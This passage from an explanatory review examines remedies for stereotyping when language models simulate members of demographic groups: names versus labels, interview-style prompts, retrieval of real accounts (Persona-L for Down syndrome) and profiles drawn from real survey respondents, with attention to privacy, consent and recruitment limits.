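A simpler remedy is to change how the prompt identifies a person's group. Wang and colleagues suggested using names instead of labels, and tested this with two names each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Names often moved the models' answers for Black men and women closer to those of real group members, with exceptions such as Llama 2's answers for Black men. The improvement was smaller for White men and women.

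This remedy addresses stereotypes that come from outsiders' descriptions, but it does little for some of the groups where the problem was worst, such as White people and people with impaired vision, whose impairment can't be inferred from a name.

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce sameness by raising GPT-4's temperature, but the text turned to gibberish before it was, by most measures, as varied as people's answers. They conclude that such techniques may make answers more varied, but that the answers are unlikely to match the full range of human experience.

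### Comparing nine kinds of prompt

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine common kinds of prompt, combining three formats with three ways of indicating a group. For the format, they either told the model that it was a person from the group, asked it to think of such a person, or presented an interview in which the person had already given their race and gender. They indicated the group with a label ("a Hispanic woman"), a category and a value ("a person of gender 'female'"), or a title and surname ("Ms. Hernandez").

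Lutz and colleagues had five open models write self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender, then counted marked words using Cheng and colleagues' method. In all five models, names and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in self-descriptions. They also reduced the share of Black people's descriptions that mentioned resilience or strength, and the share of non-White people's descriptions that focused on heritage or culture.

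The most striking difference was in the language of the responses. All the prompts were in English, but when Lutz and colleagues asked one model to think of a person labeled as Hispanic, it wrote 98.8% of the self-descriptions mainly in another language. The figure was zero when they used a name instead of the label, or kept the label but used the interview format. However, the smallest Llama model still switched languages in 12.6% of cases with the interview format.

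Fewer marked words are probably an improvement, because the real Americans in the study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues mostly described themselves in everyday language. But a prompt that fails to convey the group at all could also produce few marked words, and models sometimes misread the names. One treated a surname associated with Black Americans as French and wrote about "Mr. Jeanbaptiste," a history enthusiast from Paris.

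Names and interviews also tended to make the descriptions within each group more varied, though not in the two models that did worst overall, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Part of the gain from names may come from the study's design. The researchers used ten names per group and collected ten answers for each, but when they used a label, they gave the model the same description of the person 100 times. Ten different prompts should produce more variety than one repeated prompt, even if names have no special advantage.

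The models also answered 100 opinion questions as members of eight groups. The best model, OLMo 2 7B, gave answers that were an average distance of 0.12 from real answers when the prompt was an interview that stated the group explicitly. The distance was 0.14 with every other kind of prompt, including all those with names, and 0.25 for random answers. The paper recommends both names and interviews for matching people's opinions more closely, but this model improved only when the interview stated the group explicitly.

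Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse than random answers. In 88% of cases, the Llama model gave one answer a probability above 0.999, so it represented a divided group as almost unanimous. It often identified the most popular answer, but no prompt format made it reproduce the disagreement.

### Retrieving accounts of real lives

A prompt can also include passages about real members of a group. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, studied Persona-L, a system that uses this method with publicly available accounts to create profiles of people with Down syndrome.

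Persona-L and GPT-4o answered the same questions about education, employment and family for people of three ages and 12 occupations. A detector estimated how likely each sentence was to contain a stereotype. Over 864 pairs of responses, the average score was 33.64 for Persona-L and 34.92 for GPT-4o.

The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but tiny, at less than 4% of GPT-4o's score and about 7% of the standard deviation between responses. Persona-L also organizes its profiles around a person's abilities and needs, so retrieval may not explain the reduction.

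The stereotype detector is also unreliable. Three annotators labelled 30 sentences about Down syndrome, and GPT-4 used them to write 500 more for training. The detector was almost perfect at recognizing Down syndrome stereotypes in the test data, but the data contained only 34 of them. On Persona-L's responses, it sometimes flagged neutral sentences. It may have done well on the test only because it had learned what GPT-4's examples of stereotypes look like.

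Interviews with ten caregivers and professionals provide better evidence. The participants found much of the content accurate, including references to visual schedules and social skills groups. But the people Persona-L portrayed were relentlessly cheerful, which several participants recognized as the stereotype that people with Down syndrome are always happy. One called the portrayal "just kind of one note." The personas' speech was also too long and polished, especially in profiles of children.

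Retrieval can supply better facts without removing a stereotype from the model's tone. It can also skew the profiles. Persona-L offered no ages above 40 because its source accounts covered people aged 10 to 40, and caregivers thought this reinforced an outdated belief about how long people with Down syndrome live. Wu and colleagues also warn that any stereotypes in the retrieved documents are likely to reappear in the responses.

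The interviews didn't include anyone with Down syndrome. Caregivers know far more than most outsiders, but they are describing someone else's life. They also didn't always agree. For example, some thought the listed jobs were too ambitious, while others found them too limiting.

### Building profiles from real respondents

The surest way to get realistic combinations of attributes is to take them from real people. *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (2025) gives an example in which the profile is a list of someone's past survey answers, including where they live, their schooling and how they would split $5 with a stranger. The model then predicts how that person would react to an advertisement.

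If the respondents represent the population, these profiles avoid all three failures, because nothing in them depends on how a language model would describe a typical person.

These advantages are limited to the profiles themselves, and a model can still stereotype the people they describe. Pew's digital twins were based on real people's details, but the model still exaggerated differences between groups. GPT-4o likewise described a real engineering manager through a story about race and resilience.

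Using more of each person's answers may not help much either. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) generated profiles from 20% to 80% of the questions in the General Social Survey and compared simulated answers with real ones. It measured the difference by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. In one version of the simulation, the average distance was 0.184 with 20% of the questions, 0.183 with 60% and 0.163 with 80%. One of the three runs accounts for about half of the drop between 60% and 80%.

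Each extra answer in a profile makes the person easier to identify, which is a privacy risk. If people were equally likely to answer yes or no to each question, and the answers were independent, 28 questions would allow about as many different sets of answers as there are American adults. Real answers are correlated, so it would take more than 28 questions, but long surveys have hundreds. Removing names therefore doesn't make a profile with that many answers anonymous. Replacing exact details with broad categories makes it safer, but also removes some of what made the person distinctive.

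Consent is also a problem. Someone who agreed to answer questions about health care may not want a model to answer questions about religion or sex on their behalf, especially if a company keeps the profile and reuses it for years.

Recruiting real respondents also takes time and money. Wang and colleagues paid their 3,200 participants $12 an hour. A sample of 1,000 people provides only 1,000 profiles, so anyone who wants a million must copy them or invent new people. Rare groups are the hardest to cover. A random sample of 1,000 adults will contain about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, too few to show how much its members differ.

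The groups that models portray badly can be the hardest to recruit. Wang and colleagues chose which identities to study partly by whether the recruitment platform had enough people from each group. Wu and colleagues note that research with people who have intellectual disabilities requires care over consent and accommodations for differences in communication. Online recruitment also misses people who have never used the internet, who make up 37% of the world's population according to a figure cited by Wang and colleagues. Few of them will have written any of the text that models learn from.
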